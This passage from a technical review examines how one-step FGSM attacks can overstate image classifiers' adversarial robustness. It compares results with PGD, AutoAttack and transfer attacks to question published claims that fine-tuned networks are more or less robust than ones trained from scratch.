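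Rounding also distorts the gradient before any term reaches zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compare the largest possible 32-bit rounding error, which they put at 2⁻²³, with the size of the gradient. For a pixel that changes the margin at a rate of 1, their bound allows an error of up to 0.3% at a logit gap of 10 and about 39% at a gap of 15. To reduce the error, they rescale each image's logits so that the top two always differ by a constant t. With two classes, the error bound is lowest where t/(1 + exp(t)) is highest, at about t = 1.28. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, chosen by experiment.

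If fine-tuned models are more confident than scratch models, rounding could make them look more robust than they are in a comparison under FGSM. Nothing published about the 2020 networks shows that their logit gaps were large enough for this to happen. An experimenter can easily check by counting the test images with a zero gradient in each network, or by dividing the logits by 10 and seeing whether adversarial accuracy changes much.

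### When one large step passes over the danger

Even an exact gradient describes the loss only near the original image. FGSM always moves by the full ε, so it can jump over a region of adversarial examples and land where the network classifies the image correctly again.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker moves t brightness steps in the FGSM direction against two networks. Network C has a curved margin, (t − 2)(t − 6)/4, and network D has a straight one, 3 − t/2. Each network misclassifies the image when its margin is negative.

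| Change t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of C | 3 | 1.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Margin of D | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With a budget of 8, FGSM moves the full 8 steps in the direction that initially lowers C's margin. The margin falls, then returns to its starting value of 3, so C appears robust. PGD, moving 1 step at a time, fools C on its third move. FGSM does fool D, whose margin drops to −1. A test with FGSM at this budget would therefore rank C above D, although C fails after a change of just over 2 steps and D only after just over 6. The ratio of margin to gradient ranks them correctly, with estimates of 1.5 steps for C and 6 for D.

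Networks with catastrophic overfitting behave like C. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that, after this overfitting began, a small step along the FGSM direction fooled the network more often than the full step did. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) also found images whose loss peaked in the middle of the permitted range.

Ordinary networks have a milder form of this problem. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that their loss is strongly curved in some directions, so 20 steps of PGD do far more damage than FGSM. Adversarial training reduces this curvature, and simple attacks then work about as well as complex ones. FGSM therefore overstates the robustness of ordinary networks more than that of adversarially trained ones, as it did in Davchev and colleagues' tests.

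Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured how much a better starting point helps a one-step attack on ImageNet. They used a variant of FGSM that lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, with a budget of 16 brightness levels per pixel. Their modified attack uses half the budget for a random step, then computes the gradient at the new position and uses the other half for a step based on that gradient. Both attacks use one gradient and the same total budget.

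| Network | Error, one step | Error, random step first |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| Inception v4, ordinary | 60.2% | 70.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step attacks | 26.6% | 64.8% |

The last network had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images, so plain FGSM seemed to have raised its error rate only slightly. Adding a random step before the gradient step revealed most of the vulnerability that plain FGSM had missed. This combination also caused more errors than an attack with two gradient steps, which reached an error rate of 58.3%, so the first gradient was less useful than a random direction.

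The ordinary networks matter more for the fine-tuning question. The random step raised their error rates by 5.6 to 10.4 points, so the plain one-step attack had overstated their robustness by different amounts. If a model trained from scratch and a fine-tuned one differ by a few points under FGSM, the difference could therefore come from the shape of the loss near the images.

A large gradient does not rule out masking. The average gradient norm was 0.17 for the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks and 0.10 for the ordinary one, but the training had changed the gradient's direction. Tramèr and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the one trained on one-step attacks. Starting the attack from a random point does not fix the underlying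 weakness of one-step training. A digit classifier trained on the random-step attack had over 90% accuracy under that attack and 18.0% under PGD.

### Signs that an attack is failing

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. They also described five kinds of result that should not occur when an attack works properly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues expanded these into a longer set of checks. They write that FGSM "was never intended to be a strong attack" and that no one should use it as the only test.

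If an iterative attack does worse than FGSM, that suggests its search got stuck, because an attacker with many steps could always imitate FGSM. For example, the ballot network trained on clear marks had 100% accuracy under PGD but 50% under FGSM, with perturbations of up to 64 brightness levels. Equal results are harder to interpret, because the iterative attack may be stuck, or the loss may be nearly linear so that one step was enough.

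Zhang and colleagues' 2023 results show this sign faintly. Their scratch models scored slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM on five of the seven datasets, by at most 2.1 points. The loss is probably close to linear at half a brightness step, which would leave PGD little to gain, and the FGSM and PGD scores may come from different training runs. Still, the pattern is a reason to test those models with a second kind of attack.

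Another sign that FGSM overstates a network's robustness is that adversarial examples made on a different network cause more errors than those made on the network itself. A white-box attacker can also use transferred examples, so a white-box attack should be at least as effective as a transferred one. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks had an error rate of 26.6% under its own white-box attack and 35.2% to 36.3% under examples from four other networks. The ordinary Inception v3 had an error rate of 69.6% under the white-box attack and at most 43.8% under transferred examples.

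Another warning sign is random noise that lowers accuracy as much as an attack does, since noise should be far weaker at the same budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. John and Behmanush's DenseNet-121 fails a much cruder version of this check, since its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was no higher under random noise than under FGSM. The likely cause there is a fault in the evaluation rather than gradient masking. These checks can detect either problem but don't show which one is present.

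The last two signs concern the budget. A larger budget includes every smaller one, so accuracy should never rise as ε grows. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should reach zero. Both signs appeared when Auto-PGD with cross-entropy attacked the ballot network trained on ambiguous marks. Accuracy rose from 16.8% at 4 brightness steps to 64.7% at 16, and was still 64.4% at 255. Comparing budgets is especially useful for FGSM because it exposes overshooting. Network C above, for example, fails at a budget of 4 but passes at 8. The example commands in HKUST-KnowComp's code already run FGSM at four settings, so anyone who repeats the 2020 experiment can make this comparison without extra runs.

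A model can pass all these checks and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, even though some cases of masking show none of them. Carlini and colleagues had already called their own list neither necessary nor sufficient.

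Recent studies tend to run one or two of these checks, chosen to suit their system. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. SPSA was the weaker attack on every model but one, and the paper attributes that exception to masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) uses the transfer check on an object detector. Transferred attacks had almost no effect and white-box attacks had extreme effects, as expected when gradients are not masked. *Keep It Real* (2025) varies the noise check to test a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Replacing the gradient of one compression model with random noise gave comparable results, so the real gradient had carried little useful information and the apparent robustness was due to masking.

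*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes masking as a recurring pitfall, cites work that found it in networks trained with TRADES under some settings, and concludes that no single procedure covers every type of system. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still uses FGSM as its primary gradient-based test of medical classifiers, although it treats the results as only partial evidence of robustness. Some of those classifiers had been trained on FGSM examples, and they resisted FGSM better than the others. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network with the same attack it was trained on, because it can learn to defeat only that attack.

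If one network does better under FGSM and another does better under PGD, their average accuracies under each attack don't show which is more robust. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, a rule also used in AutoAttack. This gives each network a single adversarial accuracy, and a failed attack can't raise that score if another attack succeeds on the same image.

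## Whether the comparison holds under stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack with the same budget as FGSM, half a brightness step, so their results show how much the FGSM comparison depends on the attack being weak. The table gives the percentage of test images that each ResNet-18 classified correctly. The lead is the scratch model's score minus the fully fine-tuned model's, in percentage points.

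| Dataset | Scratch, FGSM | Fine-tuned, FGSM | Lead, FGSM | Scratch, AutoAttack | Fine-tuned, AutoAttack | Lead, AutoAttack | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 38.18 | 26.25 | 11.93 | 5.61 | 1.04 | 4.57 | −7.36 |
| NICO | 51.88 | 39.02 | 12.86 | 13.06 | 5.57 | 7.49 | −5.37 |
| Flowers | 55.20 | 39.00 | 16.20 | 3.48 | 11.35 | −7.87 | −24.07 |
| Cars | 52.20 | 25.06 | 27.14 | 3.46 | 2.46 | 1.00 | −26.14 |
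| Food | 28.86 | 12.19 | 16.67 | 2.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 | −14.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.10 | 24.52 | 38.58 | 18.61 | 0.41 | 18.20 | −20.38 |
| Alphabet | 99.87 | 75.83 | 24.04 | 99.69 | 0.00 | 99.69 | +75.65 |

The model trained from scratch remains more robust than the fine-tuned one on every dataset except Flowers. Zhang and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model did worse by every criterion, but their figures contradict this for Flowers under AutoAttack and for Food under FGSM at 2 brightness steps.

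FGSM was most misleading on Alphabet. The fine-tuned model still classified about three quarters of the letters correctly under FGSM, but none under AutoAttack. AutoAttack made the scratch model misclassify only another 0.31% of the letters. A larger FGSM step would not have revealed the fine-tuned model's total failure, because the model still classified 53.13% of the letters correctly at four times the budget. The loss around these letters must bend sharply within half a brightness step, so a single gradient predicts it poorly even over that distance.

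On Pets, NICO, Cars, Food and CIFAR-10, the scratch model's lead in percentage points shrank under the stronger attack, mainly because both models had little accuracy left. Its relative lead usually grew. On CIFAR-10, it classified 2.6 times as many images correctly as the fine-tuned model under FGSM and 45 times as many under AutoAttack. The exception was Cars, where the ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.4 and the remaining one-point lead could easily reverse in another training run.

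Small leads could also arise because the two models classified different images correctly before the attack. Such differences can't fully explain a lead larger than the trailing model's clean error rate. Under AutoAttack, the scratch model's lead exceeds the fine-tuned model's clean error rate on Alphabet, on CIFAR-10 (18.20 points against 4.46%) and narrowly on NICO (7.49 against 5.73%). It doesn't on Pets, Cars or Food, and on Flowers the fine-tuned model's lead doesn't exceed the scratch model's clean error rate. It is therefore well supported that fine-tuning reduces robustness to AutoAttack on three datasets. On the other four, the published figures can't rule out that the lead comes from differences in which images each model classified correctly before the attack.

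### The reversal on Flowers

The model trained from scratch on Flowers looked robust under ten-step PGD but not under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 61.29% on clean images, 55.96% under PGD and 3.48% under AutoAttack, so its decline ratio (the share of clean accuracy lost) was 8.7% under PGD and 94.3% under AutoAttack. The fine-tuned model's decline ratio under AutoAttack was 87.7%.

Some of the difference between PGD and AutoAttack comes from the step size. Zhang and colleagues' PGD took ten steps of ε/8 each, so a pixel has to move in the same direction eight times to reach the limit. If the gradient's sign for that pixel flips in two of the ten steps, the pixel ends at three quarters of ε, whereas FGSM always moves it the full distance. AutoAttack's versions of PGD start with steps of 2ε, sixteen times longer. Short steps are one innocent explanation for why several scratch models scored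 slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM.

But they can't explain a fall of more than 50 points. With a budget of 2 brightness steps, the Flowers scratch model still had 39.31% under PGD and 37.94% under FGSM, while AutoAttack did far more damage with a quarter of that budget. Flowers was also the only dataset on which PGD did less damage to the scratch model than FGSM at 2 brightness steps.

A difference in how the AutoAttack and PGD programs scaled pixels is unlikely to explain this if the difference was the same for every dataset. To account for the Flowers result, AutoAttack's true budget would have to exceed 2 brightness steps. But PGD at 2 brightness steps left the CIFAR-10 scratch model with 1.14% accuracy, so AutoAttack with a larger budget should have left it with almost none, and it left 18.61%.

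The remaining explanations are that the Flowers scratch model had misleading gradients, which weakened both FGSM and PGD (gradient masking), or that its AutoAttack score came from a different training run. A high success rate for the one attack in AutoAttack that uses no gradients would point to masking, but Zhang and colleagues report only the combined score for all four attacks. If masking is the cause, FGSM overstated the robustness of a scratch model on Flowers and of a fine-tuned model on Alphabet, so no single correction would fix FGSM comparisons between the two kinds of model.

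### Attacks made on the source model

FGSM is the only white-box attack in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, so the study does not directly test whether the comparison holds under stronger ones. It also includes attacks that require no access to the target network. In the transfer from MNIST to USPS, both datasets contain the digits 0 to 9, so the attacker can compute the MNIST network's loss on a USPS digit with its correct label. The attacker alters the digit with one FGSM step, using the gradient of that loss, and then gives it to the USPS network.

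At ε = 0.125, or 16 brightness steps, this attack reduced the fine-tuned USPS network's accuracy to 17.53%. The USPS network trained from scratch stayed above 80% on digits altered in the same way.

The researchers measure transferability by a quantity they call γ. It compares A_source, the target network's accuracy on examples made on the source network, with A_white, its accuracy under white-box FGSM at the same ε. The sign of γ is the sign of

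A_source − A_white

and it is normally positive, because an attacker who uses the target's own gradients should do more damage. For the fine-tuned network, γ fell below zero. White-box FGSM therefore left more than 17.53% of the digits correctly classified, although it had access to everything about the network.

A white-box attacker can also use these examples, so the fine-tuned network's true white-box accuracy is at most 17.53%, even if it scores higher under FGSM on its own gradients. The scratch network's accuracy of over 80% doesn't measure its white-box robustness, because the attacker made those examples on an unrelated network. If a digit counted as robust only when the network classified it correctly under both attacks, the fine-tuned network's lead under white-box FGSM could shrink or disappear.

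### Masked gradients or shared features

A negative γ could mean that the fine-tuned network's gradients are misleading, so FGSM misses nearby adversarial examples. It could also mean that the network kept features from its source network, so inputs that fool the source also fool the fine-tuned network.

Shared features explain why the examples hurt the fine-tuned network and not the scratch one, but not why attacks on the fine-tuned network worked less well with its own gradient than with its source's. If the fragile features are still in the network, a gradient computed on that network should reveal them at least as well. The single white-box step must also be failing in some way, either because the gradient is unreliable at the original image or because the loss curves over a distance as large as 16 brightness steps.

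Both readings may be partly right. A network fine-tuned on USPS is probably very confident about USPS digits, which would fit the small loss gradients in the study's histograms and can make its gradient a poor guide for the attack. The MNIST network never trained on USPS digits and is probably less sure of them, so its gradient may better reflect features that both networks use. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple first test would be to rescale the fine-tuned network's logits and rerun FGSM.

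Most of the same team later collected stronger evidence for shared features. In *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models* (2022), Zhang, Song and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16, an older convolutional network, from ImageNet weights on four image collections of household and office objects. Each collection had between 1,941 and 3,551 training images in 65 classes. Since ImageNet has different classes, the attacker needs a substitute for the correct label. They averaged the ImageNet network's predicted probabilities over all the images in a target class, so the substitute label for an alarm clock was mostly "analog clock", with some "stop watch" and "wall clock".

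They made adversarial examples using FGSM or 40 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. They computed these attacks on either the VGG16 that the target had started from or a ResNet-50 also trained on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of all test images that fooled the target. This percentage can't exceed the target's clean accuracy, because they attacked only images that the target had classified correctly.

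| Target data | Clean accuracy | FGSM on its own source | PGD on its own source | FGSM on ResNet-50 | PGD on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 72.02 | 25.72 | 50.41 | 9.67 | 9.05 |
| Clipart | 76.17 | 8.71 | 11.34 | 6.87 | 4.70 |
| Product | 90.65 | 36.26 | 72.75 | 26.46 | 17.00 |
| Real World | 83.03 | 27.06 | 62.16 | 16.40 | 13.76 |

PGD succeeded about twice as often as FGSM on three of the four collections when the attacker used the pretrained VGG16 that the target was fine-tuned from, but less often than FGSM on all four when the attacker used ResNet-50. PGD's extra steps seem to exploit details of one particular network, and the VGG16 targets still had those details after fine-tuning. However, ResNet-50 differs from the pretrained VGG16 in architecture as well as weights. Repeating the attack with a second VGG16, trained on ImageNet from different random weights, would show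 how much of the effect comes from inherited weights alone.

Clipart has the lowest success rate in every column of the table. Yinghua Zhang and colleagues describe it as the collection least like ImageNet. They suggest that this is why their more elaborate attack, which also uses the source network, gained little over a rival method on Clipart. The same dissimilarity may explain the low figures in the table. The 2020 study also found that attacks transferred better when the source data was closer to the target data.

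Medical imaging is a further test because its pictures look nothing like ImageNet's. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed universal perturbations for medical classifiers from 100,000 everyday photographs. The attacker needs the classifier's weights but no medical images. Perturbations with 4% of the magnitude of an average image changed the predicted label of about 80% of skin-lesion photographs and about 50% of chest X-rays. The X-ray figure was close to a ceiling because the perturbed classifier labelled most X-rays normal, and half of them were normal.

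Minagi and colleagues also trained the same architecture from random weights, using six times as many passes through the data. On X-rays and retinal scans, these networks matched the fine-tuned ones in clean accuracy to within 0.2 points. The perturbations worked less well on them, which supports the idea that fine-tuned networks inherit vulnerability from ImageNet. But the perturbations still had some effect, so networks can evidently be sensitive to such patterns without inheriting that sensitivity.

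Attacks also do not always transfer better between networks that started from the same weights. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) compared how well FGSM and PGD examples transferred between pairs of networks that started from either ImageNet or random weights. Attacks transferred better between pretrained networks for retinal photographs and chest X-rays, but better between randomly initialised networks for patches of lymph-node tissue.

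Davchev and colleagues provide a contrast with the negative γ. They attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with examples made on a DenseNet-121 that shared no starting weights with those networks.

| Attack | Trained from scratch | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| FGSM, made on DenseNet-121 | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| PGD, made on DenseNet-121 | 12.6% | 14.9% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% |

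White-box FGSM did more damage than transferred FGSM to both networks, as expected, so neither shows the warning sign found in the USPS network. But transferred PGD did more damage than white-box FGSM, even to the scratch network. White-box FGSM is therefore a weak test, since an attacker with no access to a network's gradients can do more damage by running a multi-step attack on another network and transferring the result.

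This evidence makes shared features the more likely reason that adversarial examples made on the source network fooled the fine-tuned USPS network so easily. Under either explanation, though, a negative γ means that the white-box FGSM result overstated the fine-tuned network's robustness.

### The missing re-run

No one appears to have published a re-run of the 2020 comparison with white-box PGD or AutoAttack. The 2022 study used PGD only on source networks. It also included no models trained from scratch, because the researchers thought deep networks could not be trained on a few thousand such pictures without pretraining.

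Davchev and colleagues come closest to testing this, though on different data, but both of their networks scored zero under white-box PGD. The fully fine-tuned network scored 2.3 points higher on PGD examples generated from DenseNet-121, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

HKUST-KnowComp released the two MNIST networks, so an experimenter could partly re-run the comparison with little work by replacing FGSM with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack. Running all four budgets in the example commands, probably 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps, would be worthwhile because the largest might reduce both networks' accuracy to zero, while the smaller ones could still show a difference. If the fine-tuned network kept a clear lead under AutoAttack, the 2020 conclusion would be much stronger for this transfer. If the lead vanished, FGSM had most likely missed more adversarial examples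 for the fine-tuned network than for the one trained from scratch.

### Attacks that do no more than noise

John and Behmanush tested fine-tuned networks with PGD as well as FGSM, but several of their results can't be valid measures of robustness. They report the highest and lowest accuracy for each attack over budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. The table gives clean accuracy, the highest accuracy under random noise, and the lowest accuracy under each of noise, FGSM and PGD, all in percent.

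| Network and dataset | Clean | Highest, noise | Lowest, noise | Lowest, FGSM | Lowest, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 88.37 | 50.76 | 17.24 | 17.74 | 17.60 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 66.05 | 21.24 | 4.79 | 4.79 | 5.59 |
| DenseNet-121, MNIST | 99.66 | 76.34 | 24.68 | 33.24 | 21.23 |
| DenseNet-121, SVHN | 93.88 | 68.17 | 26.82 | 26.82 | 28.28 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 86.20 | 43.09 | 32.73 | 12.89 | 14.35 |
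| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-100 | 61.09 | 17.79 | 10.97 | 3.49 | 4.10 |
| MobileNet-V2, MNIST | 99.49 | 92.25 | 90.13 | 10.22 | 69.62 |
| MobileNet-V2, SVHN | 93.42 | 69.49 | 57.65 | 20.15 | 22.80 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 92.44 | 51.15 | 40.32 | 23.02 | 23.20 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 73.18 | 24.10 | 12.30 | 7.67 | 6.53 |
| ResNet50, MNIST | 99.50 | 73.63 | 7.31 | 36.94 | 31.89 |
| ResNet50, SVHN | 95.26 | 71.68 | 65.09 | 36.20 | 34.18 |

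For DenseNet-121, the lowest and highest scores under noise are identical to those under FGSM on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The highest are 21.24% and 68.17%, respectively. Random noise and a gradient attack are unlikely to match to two decimal places four times by chance. The noise figures seem to be the wrong ones, because the other two networks never scored below 57% under noise on SVHN, while DenseNet-121's reported noise score of 26.82% is in the range of the gradient attacks. John and Behmanush may have entered FGSM results in the wrong table, or their program may have run FGSM when they asked for noise. They make a similar mistake in their text, which gives MobileNet's clean accuracy as 68.17% to 90.13%, although both numbers are scores under noise in their tables.

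A copying error can't explain the rest. The implausible loss of accuracy under very faint noise, already noted for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, appears in nearly the whole study. In eleven of the twelve rows, even the highest accuracy under noise is 23 to 49 points below clean accuracy. One possible cause is clipping pixel values on the wrong scale. Many programs first shift these values so that their average is about zero. If the attack program then clips them to the range from 0 to 1, it turns every pixel darker than average into the same shade, whatever the budget. Running the attack program with ε = 0 would expose such a fault, since accuracy should then equal clean accuracy.

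In seven of the twelve rows, the lowest score under PGD was also higher than the lowest under FGSM. Most of these differences are under 3 points and could come from PGD taking steps that were too short or too few. The gap is much larger for MobileNet-V2 on MNIST, where the lowest scores were 69.62% under PGD and 10.22% under FGSM. PGD must have failed there because of a poor step size, misleading gradients or a bug. For ResNet50 on MNIST, random noise lowered the score far more than either attack did, which suggests that neither attack was working properly.

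These faults affect the study's advice. John and Behmanush recommend MobileNet for MNIST because it did well under most attacks. But an attacker can choose the attack that works best, and FGSM alone reduced MobileNet's accuracy to 10.22%, about what guessing would score on ten digits. DenseNet-121 would rank first on MNIST if models were compared by their lowest accuracy under any of the three perturbations, with 21.23%, but even that ranking depends on an evaluation that needs to be repeated.
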